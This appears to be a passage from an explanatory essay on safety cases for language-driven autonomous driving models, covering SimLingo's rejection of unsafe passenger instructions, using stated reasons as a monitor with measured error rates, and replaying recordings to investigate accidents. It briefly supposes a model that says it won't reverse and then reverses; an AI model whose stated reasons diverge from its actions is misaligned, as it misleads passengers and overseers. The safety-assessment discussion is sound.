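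The main new danger is that a passenger might give an unsafe instruction, such as telling the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. Yu and colleagues therefore divide part of the argument into two claims, that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones, and then divide each claim by driving situation. Other developers can reuse this structure and fill in their own evidence.

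The hazard analysis lists commentary as one of SimLingo's five functions, alongside reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. The developer has to test the comments because a wrong one could mislead a passenger, but they aren't automatically evidence that the car drives safely. SimLingo could write that it won't reverse and then reverse anyway, so evidence for the claim that it rejects dangerous instructions has to come from what the car does. The safety case applies only to the CARLA driving simulator, where SimLingo runs.

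Yu and colleagues say that explanations increase passengers' sense of safety. That may be good for passengers, but a safety case is about actual risk, and passengers can feel safe in a dangerous car.

A developer could still make limited use of stated reasons as evidence by presenting them as a monitor with a measured error rate. The developer might claim, for example, that a change in the stated reason detects 60 per cent of large path changes in heavy fog, with false alarms in 10 per cent of the other cases. An assessor can check those numbers and decide whether another safeguard covers the remaining 40 per cent, without having to judge whether the reasons sound sensible.

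### Finding the cause of an accident

Neither NVIDIA's clips nor SimLingo's simulated driving can show that an explanation has established the cause of a real accident. Accident investigation nevertheless seems like the most natural use for explanations, since investigators need to know why the car did what it did. Official preparations are mostly about data. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, describes work on the UN's data recorder, which is meant to support both safety monitoring and incident investigation.

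With good enough recordings, investigators may not need an explanation method. They can feed the recorded images and sensor readings into the same version of the software and check whether it makes the same mistake. Then they can change one thing at a time, such as the glare in the images, the readings from another sensor, the car's speed or the pedestrian's position. If the car brakes once they remove the glare, glare was part of the cause in the replay. This is the same kind of experiment that detected all seven disturbances in the driving clips, applied to one event.

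Replay requires detailed records. Fourteen seconds of camera images may leave out other sensor readings or earlier events that affected the plan, and the manufacturer may have updated the software since the accident. A model that plans partly at random may not repeat its mistake unless the recorder also stored the random seed. These problems are practical examples of Japan's concern about reproducibility, and regulators could address several of them by specifying what manufacturers must keep.

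An explanation could help investigators decide what to change first when they experiment on a recording. A long recording allows thousands of experiments, and a heat map that is bright on a reflection in a shop window suggests changing the reflection. The sentence the model wrote at the time is worth recording for the same reason. If it wrote "the lane ahead is clear" while the images show a pedestrian, investigators have a reason to examine detection before braking. They would still have to check whether the sentence is a good guide to the fault, because Priyadershi and Frtunikj point out that the text and the path may come from shared information without either controlling the other.

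Manufacturers could test whether explanations help before anyone depends on them in a real investigation. They could introduce known faults into a driving model, record the resulting failures in a simulator, and give the recordings to two groups of investigators, only one of which gets the explanations. They could then measure how many causes each group identifies correctly, how long it takes, and how often an explanation leads investigators to the wrong cause.
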